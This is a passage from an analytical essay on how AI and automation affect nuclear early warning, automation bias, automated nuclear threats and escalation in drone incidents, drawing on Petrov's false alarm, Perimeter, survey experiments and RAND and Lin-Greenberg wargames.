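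In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz sets out the reasons to worry about faster warfare. Armed forces want AI partly to act faster than an opponent can respond. A government losing a conventional war at that pace may fear that the next attack will kill its leaders before they can make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. It would then be more tempted to launch on warning or delegate the authority to launch. Haste also makes people rely on intuition when they most need to think carefully.

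Horowitz also presents the contrary claim that faster detection gives leaders more time. If software cuts detection and confirmation from 8 minutes to 3, the leader in the example has 20 minutes to decide instead of 15, or 5 instead of none if the missiles are closer. The extra time might be long enough for a second sensor to show that nothing is coming. But better software can save at most the 8 minutes that detection and confirmation take, while a rival that moves its missiles closer can take away 15. The leader also gains time only by trusting the software's answer. If the staff spend the extra five minutes checking it, they may be using the time well, but the leader has no more time to decide than before.

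Horowitz doubts that faster conventional war would change nuclear plans much, because those plans already assume that a conventional war has gone badly. The pressure to decide quickly is weaker for a state whose submarines would survive an attack, since it can wait until warheads explode before choosing how to respond. But the United States and Russia, which both have submarines at sea, still keep the option of launching silo missiles on warning, because they could lose the silos if they waited.

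Speed is more dangerous when machines act on their own. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off American share prices in minutes. The market recovered, but the bombing of a city could not be undone.

### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Tensions were high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Petrov told his superiors, correctly, that the system had malfunctioned. By the usual account, the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of missile engines.

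Petrov later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew that the system was new, and ground radars had detected nothing. The first reason depended on an idea of what an American attack would be for, rather than on the data. It could have been wrong, since an attacker might begin with a few missiles aimed at command posts.

Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine, but this is hard to establish because Soviet leaders would still have had to order a launch, and they too would have had no confirmation from radar. The incident does show that a warning system can fail in a way its designers did not expect, at a time when leaders are ready to believe its warnings.

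American systems failed too. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on live warning screens as a large Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another false warning. Zatsepina points out that the known incidents may be only a fraction of the total, because governments keep such records secret. An AI system trained on the published cases would be trained on an incomplete record of how false alarms arise and why people rejected them.

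### What Perimeter was for

The Soviet Union also prepared for the opposite problem, a real attack that killed its leaders before they could respond. It built the Perimeter system described earlier, often called Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had activated the system, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Only if it detected an explosion and had lost its communications link to the leadership did it transfer launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. Special rockets would then broadcast the launch order to the missile forces.

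Accounts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, and some version may still be active. In most accounts, a person still made the final decision. It also needed to detect explosions, so sunlight on clouds could not have set it off.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, argued that it made war less likely. Leaders who received an uncertain warning could activate the system and wait, knowing that their forces would retaliate even if the warning was real and they were killed. This is a serious argument for some kinds of automation, because such a system removes the main reason to launch on warning. But the argument depends on the machine working correctly. Perimeter might have registered an accidental explosion during a communications failure as an attack on the leadership.

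Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have called for the United States to build its own version, because faster and stealthier missiles could leave a president too little time to respond. The problem is real because submarine crews that survive an attack still need an order to fire. The United States has long tried to solve it with airborne command posts, which keep people in charge.

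### Why most alarms could be false

If attacks are rare, most of the alarms from even a very accurate warning system can be false. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any day is 1 in 10,000, the system detects 99 percent of attacks, and it gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Over a million days there would be about 100 attacks, and the system would detect about 99 of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 99 of 1,099 alarms, or 9 percent, would be true.

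Detecting more attacks hardly raises the share of alarms that are true. If the system caught 99.9 percent of attacks, that share would still be about 9 percent. Cutting false alarms to 1 day in 100,000 would raise it to 91 percent, because there would be only about 10 false alarms in a million days.

The answer also depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm.

| Chance of attack on a given day | Chance of a false alarm on a given day | Share of alarms that are true |
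|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 91% |

A 1 in 10,000 daily chance of attack is probably too high for peacetime, since it would mean an attack about every 27 years. If the true figure is 1 in a million, most alarms from even the better system are false. In a severe crisis the chance might rise to 1 in 100, and leaders would then have good reason to believe an alarm even from the worse system. But false alarms may also become more common in a crisis, because there are more aircraft in the air, more exercises and more jamming.

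A more accurate warning system also makes each false alarm more dangerous. In the earlier first-strike example, leaders with exposed arsenals were better off attacking if they thought an enemy attack was more than 40 percent likely, while leaders with secure arsenals had to be 95 percent sure. If similar thresholds apply to launching on warning, neither group would act on an alarm that was true 9 percent of the time, but leaders with exposed arsenals would act on one that was true 91 percent of the time. They would face a false alarm about once every 270 years instead of about once every three, but would probably respond to it by launching.

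### Why nobody can measure the error rate

Engineers can count the false alarms a system gives in peacetime, but rare errors take a long time to measure. To be 95 percent confident that a system averages less than one false alarm per 100,000 days, they would need about 300,000 days without one, which is more than 800 years. They could replay old sensor data to test new software faster, but most of that data comes from quiet days.

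A low rate of false alarms is also of little use unless the system catches real attacks, since a system that never gave an alarm would have no false ones. To balance false alarms against missed attacks, engineers need examples of real attacks and of false alarms. They have no real nuclear attacks to learn from, so they would have to use simulated ones, which may leave out whatever makes a real one unusual.

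Software can learn to recognise a missile because space launches, missile tests and recent wars have provided many recordings of real ones. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes how a program could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or look for unusual readings that suggest a faulty sensor. The second method might have helped in 1980. But Agahi also points out that judging whether a launch is a genuine threat requires political and military context. Software that recognises missiles very well may still have no examples of the start of a nuclear war to learn from.

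An enemy may also try to deceive the system. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that making AI robust against deliberate deception has proved very hard. A hacker who wanted to cause a false alarm would choose the moment when leaders were most likely to believe it, so the rate of false alarms in peacetime would be a poor guide to the danger.

The traditional protection against false alarms is to use two kinds of sensor. If a satellite and a radar each give false alarms on 1 day in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same day only once in a million days. If each also detects 99 percent of attacks, 99 percent of joint alarms will be true even when the chance of attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000. But if one AI program interprets the data from both sensors, a flaw in that program could make both appear to show an attack, and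 the country could lose much of the benefit of having two.

### Do people trust machines too much?

Petrov's example is reassuring only if other officers would also have doubted the system. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence, is a reason to think many would not.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March, one battery's software classified a British Tornado as a missile homing in on radar, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. In April, another battery shot down a US Navy fighter misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a complicated series of human and machine failures, including an established practice of relying on the automatic settings. Base rates probably mattered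 too, because coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions while Iraq fired few missiles, so even a low error rate put many friendly aircraft at risk.

Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults respond to such advice, with 1,000 people from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape and practised five times with feedback. They then did ten harder rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most of these rounds, they received advice after answering and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training, and whether the advice was correct.

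People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. After advice from an AI, the predicted rate of changing an answer was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them better judges of it. People who did badly in practice were also more likely to follow the AI. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right.

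The pattern fits the theory, but the differences are modest, and some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. No lives depended on the survey answers, and trained officers might behave quite differently.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, who did the same task. The cadets changed their answers 14 percent of the time and the civilians 23 percent. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets trusted the advice more appropriately, perhaps because of their training.

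A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 percent, hardly better than guessing. People who know the answer have less reason to take advice. The cadets' skill does not explain why they paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. That difference is the best evidence in the study that training helps. But a cadet who has just learned to recognise an aircraft's wings can check the machine's answer by looking, which an officer in a warning bunker usually cannot do.

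People can also trust machines too little. The American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

High accuracy may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of automation bias when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a warning system gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, and its operators, who are used to this, reject 99 percent of them. A false warning then reaches the leadership on 1 day in 100,000. If a new system gives a false alarm on only 1 day in 100,000, but operators trust it and reject only half, a false warning reaches the leadership on 1 day in 200,000. False alarms have become 100 times rarer, but the number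 reaching the leadership has only halved.

### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* models how these errors might change over time. In the first stage, people overestimate what a new technology can do, so automation bias is most dangerous. Accidents and disappointments then lead to a trust gap, in which the technology keeps improving but people trust it less than they should. In the third stage, which Horowitz calls calibration, experience brings expectations into line with performance.

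The trust gap has its own risks. Union generals in the American Civil War distrusted breech-loading and repeating rifles even though the weapons worked well, and their armies probably fought worse as a result. In a nuclear crisis, officers might ignore software that had correctly identified a warning as false. Horowitz thinks a little excess distrust could still be useful in detecting missile attacks, as protection against automation bias.

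The model can reconcile the two sides of the debate, because AI may be dangerous at one stage and helpful at another. But nuclear warning may never reach the third stage. People learn how far to trust a tool by using it and finding out when it was right, but an officer may serve for decades without seeing a real attack. Software also changes much faster than rifles did, so an officer who had learned the weaknesses of one version might have to start again with the next.

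Besides discussing trust, Horowitz argues that governments sure they could retaliate after a nuclear attack will automate less dangerously. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, whose arsenals are small and exposed, might be more tempted to take risks with automation. Horowitz adds that autocrats may also favour automation because they worry that their own officers will disobey a launch order.

Perimeter both supports and complicates this claim. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, many on submarines, so it had plenty of weapons that could survive an attack. But its leaders feared that American missiles in Europe could kill them within minutes. The claim fits Perimeter only if second-strike capability includes leaders who can give the order and the communications to send it. This makes it harder to predict which governments will automate, because outsiders can estimate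 how many missiles would survive an attack more easily than they can judge how safe a leader feels.

Some automation might also make a second strike more secure, because uncrewed submarines or aircraft that could stay on patrol for months would be harder to destroy than a few that must keep returning to base. But they would have nobody on board to question a mistaken order, and a government that lost contact with one might not know what that vehicle would do.

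### Would an automated threat be more believable?

A government might also automate its nuclear forces to frighten a rival into giving way. A threat to use nuclear weapons over a limited dispute is hard to believe, because the rival could retaliate. Strategists often compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because only the other driver can still avoid the crash. Schwartz and Horowitz reason that handing the launch decision to a computer could have the same effect, since fear of retaliation would not stop a computer from launching.

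Three experiments in Britain tested this. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked Russian forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft.

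In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public in 2023, people who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO attacked about 12 percentage points higher than people who read about the ordinary threat did. They also put the risk of an accidental Russian launch more than 13 points higher. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed attacking, compared with about 11 percent of the other group. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, used milder wording that did not stress that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on support for attacking was no longer statistically significant.

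In the third experiment, in October 2024, 117 members of Parliament each read both versions. They were about 9 points less likely to support attacking when the threat was automated. But they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 percent in both cases and did not think an accident was significantly more likely with automation.

Schwartz and Horowitz treat all three results as evidence that automation can help a government make threats, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests because the results do not fit together well. Automation was supposed to make people back down by making the threat more believable, but the politicians backed down without finding it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought that a computer-controlled threat would give them a better excuse to the public. Both explanations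 are possible, but the experiment did not test them.

Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. In a real crisis, a government would struggle to prove that it had given up control, because it could have kept a secret way to cancel the launch.

The government making the threat runs a considerable risk of launching by mistake. If its sensors give a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000 and it leaves the system on for a 30-day crisis, the chance of a mistaken launch is about 3 percent. If false alarms rise to 1 day in 100 during the crisis, the chance is about 26 percent. The rival government also has to avoid setting off the system by accident, which would be difficult with aircraft flying near the border.

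*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) contrasts this offensive use with Perimeter, which it describes as fundamentally defensive. A rival must also know about an automated threat to be frightened by it, whereas the Soviet Union could keep Perimeter secret and still use it to reassure its own leaders.

### What is in nuclear command today

There is little public evidence that any government is handing nuclear launch decisions to modern AI. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on AI for intelligence analysis, planning and office work. Some nuclear work continues, such as using AI to protect command networks from hackers.

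AI comes closest to the decision to use nuclear weapons in early warning. American systems already detect and track possible missiles partly automatically, and people interpret the results. In 2024, according to Agahi, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. The first project aims to lower the false-alarm rate, which matters most in the base-rate calculation. The second could also help, but it might make separate sensors depend on the same software.

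Other uses are further from the decision to launch. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* describes a plan to give crews who maintain the ageing Minuteman III missiles a single AI interface for data now scattered across about 60 disconnected systems. An error there might leave a missile out of service but would be very unlikely to start a war.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* expresses more concern than Scharre and Depp, mainly because it counts more systems as nuclear. Intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting software can affect what leaders believe about an attack, even if none is part of nuclear command. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep a human in control of launch, but those promises do not cover these systems.

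The organisation wants every nuclear power to hold regular fail-safe reviews, which are independent examinations of how an accident, a mistake or an unauthorised person could cause a nuclear launch. It warns that reviewers can no longer assume systems will behave as designed or that engineers can test them adequately. A government could carry out such a review without waiting for its rivals or showing them the results, which makes it easier to arrange than a treaty.

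## Blurred thresholds and misread signals

A fail-safe review looks for accidents inside a country's own nuclear forces, but a government can also end up in a larger war by misjudging how a rival will interpret its actions. Thresholds help prevent this. The first death is one of the clearest, because both sides expect a government to respond when an enemy kills its people. Schelling thought rivals could recognise this kind of all-or-nothing line without talking. Drones now fly many of the missions on which people used to die, and rivals have not settled what an attack on a drone means.

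### What losing a machine warrants

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) begins with this contrast, which shows how differently a state can respond to losing a drone and losing a crewed jet. The comparison is imperfect, because a jet is worth far more than a small drone and one of the jet's two airmen died.

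Existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air often do not fit uncrewed craft, according to Tom Shugart, a retired American submarine commander at the think tank CNAS who ran a tabletop game on the problem (Breaking Defense, 2024). Some require precautions that such craft cannot take, such as keeping a lookout on duty at all times. Others, including memoranda between Washington and Beijing, explicitly cover only ships and aircraft with crews. In Canfil's experiment, lawyers were reluctant to stretch this kind of narrow wording to something new.

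### The Global Hawk, June 2019

Early on 20 June 2019, an Iranian missile destroyed an American RQ-4 Global Hawk over or near the Strait of Hormuz. The Global Hawk is a large, unarmed surveillance drone, and this one cost about $130 million. Tensions were already high because Washington blamed Iran for attacks on two oil tankers, and Iran had fired at another American drone a week earlier.

The two governments disagreed about where the drone was and what the attack meant. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, while an American general put it about 34 kilometres from the Iranian coast. The commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, Hossein Salami, called the shooting a "clear, decisive, firm and accurate message", according to statements collected by USIP (2019), an American institute. President Trump said he found it hard to believe that the attack was intentional and suspected someone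 "loose and stupid". Vice President Pence also doubted that Iran's top leaders had authorised it. If Salami was telling the truth, Iran meant the attack as a signal and Trump misread it as a blunder.

Trump approved strikes on Iranian radar and missile sites, then called them off. He said a general had told him that about 150 people would die, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. He had already said that a crew on board would have made "a big, big difference". The United States instead launched a cyberattack on Iranian military computers and imposed new sanctions.

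Iran also appears to have treated crewed and uncrewed aircraft differently. A Revolutionary Guards commander said that an American P-8 patrol plane with 35 people aboard had entered Iranian airspace at the same time, and that Iran had chosen not to shoot it down. The Pentagon confirmed that a P-8 was nearby. The claim that Iran chose to spare it is harder to trust because it made Iran look restrained.

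The case is mixed evidence that drones keep crises small, though it is often cited as proof. If Iran chose the drone because it was empty, it might not have attacked at all had only crewed aircraft been flying. Trump's explanation is also open to doubt. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had advised caution, and the British ambassador privately suspected that Trump was worried about how a new war would look in the 2020 election. American leaders also had no settled view of what the loss warranted, since they prepared an attack expected to kill many people and then decided it was excessive.

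The crisis also provides little direct evidence about AI, because human operators were flying the drone remotely. It is better evidence about what happens when an aircraft has no crew on board.

### Wargames with and without a crew

Lin-Greenberg tested this difference by randomly assigning 28 people with military experience to seven teams and giving each team 30 minutes to advise an American commander in a crisis. In the scenario, a country called Katunia uses a missile to shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Only the aircraft differed between teams. Four teams read that it was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

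| What the teams did | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crew lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned to send forces to the wreckage | 1, if easy | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Worried that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |

The sample is only seven teams, but the pattern is unlikely to be chance. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that they were exactly the three that had lost a crew.

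The players' discussions help explain the result. Those who had lost a drone made jokes, and one concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." But they also worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, and their proposals included escorting future drones with fighter jets and threatening force if another drone was attacked. Players who had lost a crew talked about punishment and bringing home the dead, though they too tried to choose targets that would limit further escalation.

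A survey of 158 American officers supported the finding. They chose among five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike, and on average chose milder ones when the aircraft was a drone. The difference held even when the pilot of the crewed aircraft was rescued, so deaths alone cannot explain it.

All the players had American military experience, and politicians or officers elsewhere might respond differently. The scenarios also differed in price as well as in crew, because a Predator is a cheap, ageing drone that costs about $4 million, against $17 million for an MC-12. The teams that had lost people never discussed price, so it probably mattered little to them, but players might have joked less about losing a more expensive drone such as a Global Hawk. Real governments sometimes hold back even after losing a crew. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane,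 killing 31 people, and the United States sent a large naval force but did not strike.

The games also began after the aircraft had been shot down, so they could not show whether drones make shootdowns more common. In a further wargame on that question, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more prone to shoot down a rival's drones if they expected no retaliation. Vercesi's *The Remote Revolution* (2026), a report of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, describes his argument as having two sides: an "escalation control effect", which makes drone incidents less likely to grow into wars, and a "moral hazard effect", which leads governments to take more risks when no crew is involved. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News, in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, that drones have widened the range of situations in which leaders will use force, although the confrontations do not necessarily escalate.

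### RAND's game with machines on both sides

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports a two-sided wargame that followed a crisis through several rounds. It was set in a future where China dominated East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. All four had AI and autonomous weapons. The designers wanted to know whether machines that decide quickly could make a conflict escalate just as quickly.

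According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, American and Japanese ships in the game held an exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which both Japan and China claim. They set their missile defences to full autonomy to show resolve, and China only watched. China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, a move the American players could not understand. After that blockade failed, China used submarines and drones to stop Japanese ships from leaving port, and an uncrewed cargo ship sank. The allies sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft.

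Nobody had died up to that point. The allies then decided that China had gone too far and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, causing casualties. The game ended with the American side considering an attack on China's aircraft carriers. Yuna Wong, who led the study, recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring, and said that the first deaths made it "a different game".

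Signals failed in two ways. Setting a ship's defences to full autonomy was meant to show commitment, like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, but a rival cannot see a software setting. The Americans could easily see the one-ship blockade but had trouble telling what it was for. If an admiral had ordered it, they could at least have asked what an admiral would want from it. RAND expects machines to be especially bad at recognising when an opponent is trying to calm things down. That was a reasonable worry in 2020, though modern language models can discuss such signals fluently, and researchers have since tested how they behave in simulated crises.

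The study also compares mixtures of people and machines. RAND thinks escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines face the danger, because there is time to think and losing machines is easier to accept than losing people. It is most likely when machines make the decisions and people face the danger. In the game, the American and Japanese side was closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. But the safer arrangement left the allies reacting while China chose when to escalate.

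RAND concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but the sequence of moves supports a different explanation at least as well. The allied players took the most important step when they sank the crewed submarine, after deciding that China's behaviour was unacceptable. China may have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft was safe, and it misjudged how many such attacks its opponents would accept. The result also comes from a single game about imagined machines, and different players or assumptions about AI could have changed it.

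### How the two sets of games fit together

The results are more compatible than they first appear. Lin-Greenberg found that people respond mildly when they lose one machine. In RAND's game, attacks on machines multiplied until the allies killed a crew, and China then responded much as Lin-Greenberg's teams did when they lost a crew. A threshold at the first human death can hold for a while and still encourage the attacks on machines that eventually lead one side to kill someone.

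Whether drones make war less likely overall therefore depends on how many more incidents they cause. As an invented example, suppose two rivals would have 2 shooting incidents a year with crewed aircraft, each with a 10 percent chance of starting a wider conflict. The yearly risk is 19 percent. If drones cut the chance per incident to 2 percent, the yearly risk would be about 10 percent with 5 incidents, about the same as before with 10, and 33 percent with 20. This assumes that the tenth loss is as easy to tolerate as the first. Lin-Greenberg expects a country to lose patience if losses start to weaken its forces.

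In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) makes the optimistic case that drones add rungs to the escalation ladder, giving leaders more choices short of war. These choices help only if both sides rank their severity in the same order. In RAND's game, China may have ranked sinking an empty cargo ship well below a serious attack, while Japan had reason to see it as a threat to its trade.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports less worrying results from crisis simulations in early 2023, which randomly varied how much players knew about a rival's use of AI and how advanced that AI was. These differences had no observable effect on strategy, and players kept combining diplomacy, economic pressure and other familiar tools. This is evidence that the label "AI" does not by itself make people reckless. But the simulations tested how players responded to beliefs about a rival's technology,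 whereas the danger in RAND's game came from what the machines did.

The article *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* argues that existing theories of deterrence no longer apply, a claim that goes much further than any of these results. The decisions of Lin-Greenberg's teams suggest otherwise. The teams weighed reputation, proportion and the risk of a counter-attack, as Schelling would have expected, but put a lower value on what they had lost.

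### When an error looks like an attack

An autonomous weapon may also do something its owner never intended. If a patrol drone mistakes another country's fishing boat for an attacker and sinks it, the drone's owner may need days to find the fault. The boat's government sees only the sinking, and has to decide much sooner whether to believe the owner's claim that it was an accident. That claim proves little, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same.

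In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. Nobody died, but India took two days to admit the mistake publicly. Pakistan protested and did not retaliate, though it would have had much more reason to suspect an attack during a crisis. India later dismissed three air force officers, a sacrifice that made its account more believable. If software had fired the missile by itself, there might have been nobody obvious to dismiss.

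Drones over Europe repeatedly pose the same problem. RUSI's *Options for a NATO Multinational Drone-Interception Squadron* reports a steady rise in incursions into NATO airspace over the 18 months to September 2026, mostly by Russian drones but sometimes by stray Ukrainian ones. Dutch fighters shot down several Russian drones in September 2025. Zvenyhorodskyi (*In Russia's Long Drone Shadow*, 2026) thinks Moscow is deliberately testing Europe's defences. That may well be true of the overall pattern, but it does not show that any particular incursion was deliberate, because jamming can also throw a drone off course. The law is uncertain too. *Drones Over Europe* (van Benthem and Schmitt, 2026) examines how the ban on the use of force applies when a state causes harm unintentionally.

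Uncertainty about whether an incident was deliberate can help to keep the peace. A government that does not want a war can choose to treat the incident as a mistake, as Trump partly did in 2019 after Iran shot down an American drone. But the other side may learn that it can do the same thing again. Two autonomous systems might also exchange fire before either government has time to call the first incident a mistake. Some scholars therefore want rivals to agree in advance on how to handle incidents involving autonomous systems.

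### Attacks on shared systems

The most dangerous misunderstanding would be mistaking a conventional attack for the start of a nuclear one. This could happen because conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment. American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear attack and also help intercept conventional missiles. China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead. An enemy fighting a conventional war therefore has ordinary military reasons to attack things that the victim also needs for nuclear retaliation. James Acton called this problem entanglement in a 2018 article.

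Losing a satellite that supports both nuclear warning and conventional defences can raise leaders' fear of a nuclear strike even when their rival plans none. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that the rival is preparing a nuclear first strike. A rival preparing one would destroy the satellite 90 percent of the time, but a rival with no nuclear plans might still destroy it 30 percent of the time to weaken conventional defences. After losing the satellite, the leaders should put the chance of a coming nuclear strike at 25 percent (0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.27)).

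That is below the 40 percent at which leaders with exposed arsenals did better to strike first in the earlier calculation, but above the 14 percent that applied if they were also losing a conventional war. Using the same satellite for nuclear and conventional forces makes each attack on it less alarming, but makes such attacks much more common. If it served only nuclear forces, a conventional attacker might destroy it just 1 percent of the time. Its loss would then imply a 91 percent chance of a nuclear strike, but a conventional attack would rarely cause that alarm.

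AI could make these problems even more common. Software that finds and ranks targets may be unable to tell a nuclear-armed launcher from a conventional one that looks identical. Commanders can put a nuclear site on a no-strike list only if someone has identified it. If AI also combines conventional and nuclear warning data in one network, that network becomes another target with both conventional and nuclear roles.

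The war in Ukraine offers some reassurance. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian radar that warns of nuclear attack. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and hit perhaps 20 military aircraft, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service said software could guide the drones if they lost contact with their pilots. Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has none, so Russian leaders had no reason to think a Ukrainian nuclear strike would follow. They would have found the same attacks by the United States much harder to interpret.

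### Johnson and the ceiling on small wars

Governments may run these risks because they trust nuclear weapons to keep a small war from growing. In a 1965 essay, the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that the more stable the nuclear balance is, the less stable relations are at lower levels of violence. If neither side can win a nuclear war, each may feel safer starting a limited one. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox, and Colby's worry about too much stability is a version of it.

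In *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, Johnson (2024) distinguishes two readings of the paradox. On the "red-line" reading, which Johnson considers dominant, nuclear stalemate limits violence, and states can fight below that limit with negligible risk. On the "brinkmanship" reading, there is no firm limit, and a state may start a small conflict precisely because it could get out of control, hoping to frighten the other side into concessions.

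Johnson favours the brinkmanship reading and thinks AI strengthens the case for it. AI makes fighting faster and more complex, so people have less control over where it leads. AI also does not remove the confusion of war, a point Johnson connects to his earlier work, *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021). His example is Hamas's attack in October 2023, which surprised Israel despite its excellent surveillance and cyber capabilities.

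The argument depends on whether leaders notice the danger. Suppose a government values a border raid at 5 and a nuclear war at −1,000. The raid makes sense only if it adds less than 0.5 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war. Leaders who think it adds 0.1 points will go ahead, even if AI has raised the true figure to 1 point. That would be a terrible mistake, and leaders who understood the new risk would hold back.

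Johnson quotes Robert Jervis's analogy that better brakes would not make the game of chicken safer, because the drivers would go faster. By that reasoning, drivers who know their brakes have become worse should slow down. AI is therefore most likely to weaken the ceiling where its faults are hidden, as they plausibly are in systems that have never fought a comparable enemy.

Johnson illustrates the danger with two fictional crises between the United States and China over Taiwan. In the first, a chain of threats and counter-threats leads to a limited nuclear exchange that neither side intended. Johnson says the stories are meant to challenge assumptions, not to predict. Using fiction is understandable because no two nuclear powers have fought a war with advanced AI, and statistical models built on past wars cannot include new technology.

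He also admits that such stories cannot be proved false, that they tend to repeat the assumptions of their time, and that they often treat technology as magic. American think tanks, for example, used the novel *Ghost Fleet* to argue for a faster military shift towards Asia. A good scenario can refute the claim that the ceiling is unbreakable by showing that an outcome is possible, but it cannot show how likely that outcome is, because the writer chooses every step. A story with ten steps, each with an even chance of following from the last, has a probability of about 1 in 1,000, though many other stories might end the same way. Wargames have an advantage here, since opposing players can do things the designer did not expect.

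### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 provide evidence about the ceiling, but not much about AI. In April, gunmen had killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India attacked nine sites it called militant camps. Pakistan said it shot down several Indian jets, and India later admitted some losses. Both countries then sent large numbers of drones across the border, the first such exchange between nuclear powers. On 10 May they attacked each other's air bases, and that afternoon they agreed to a ceasefire.

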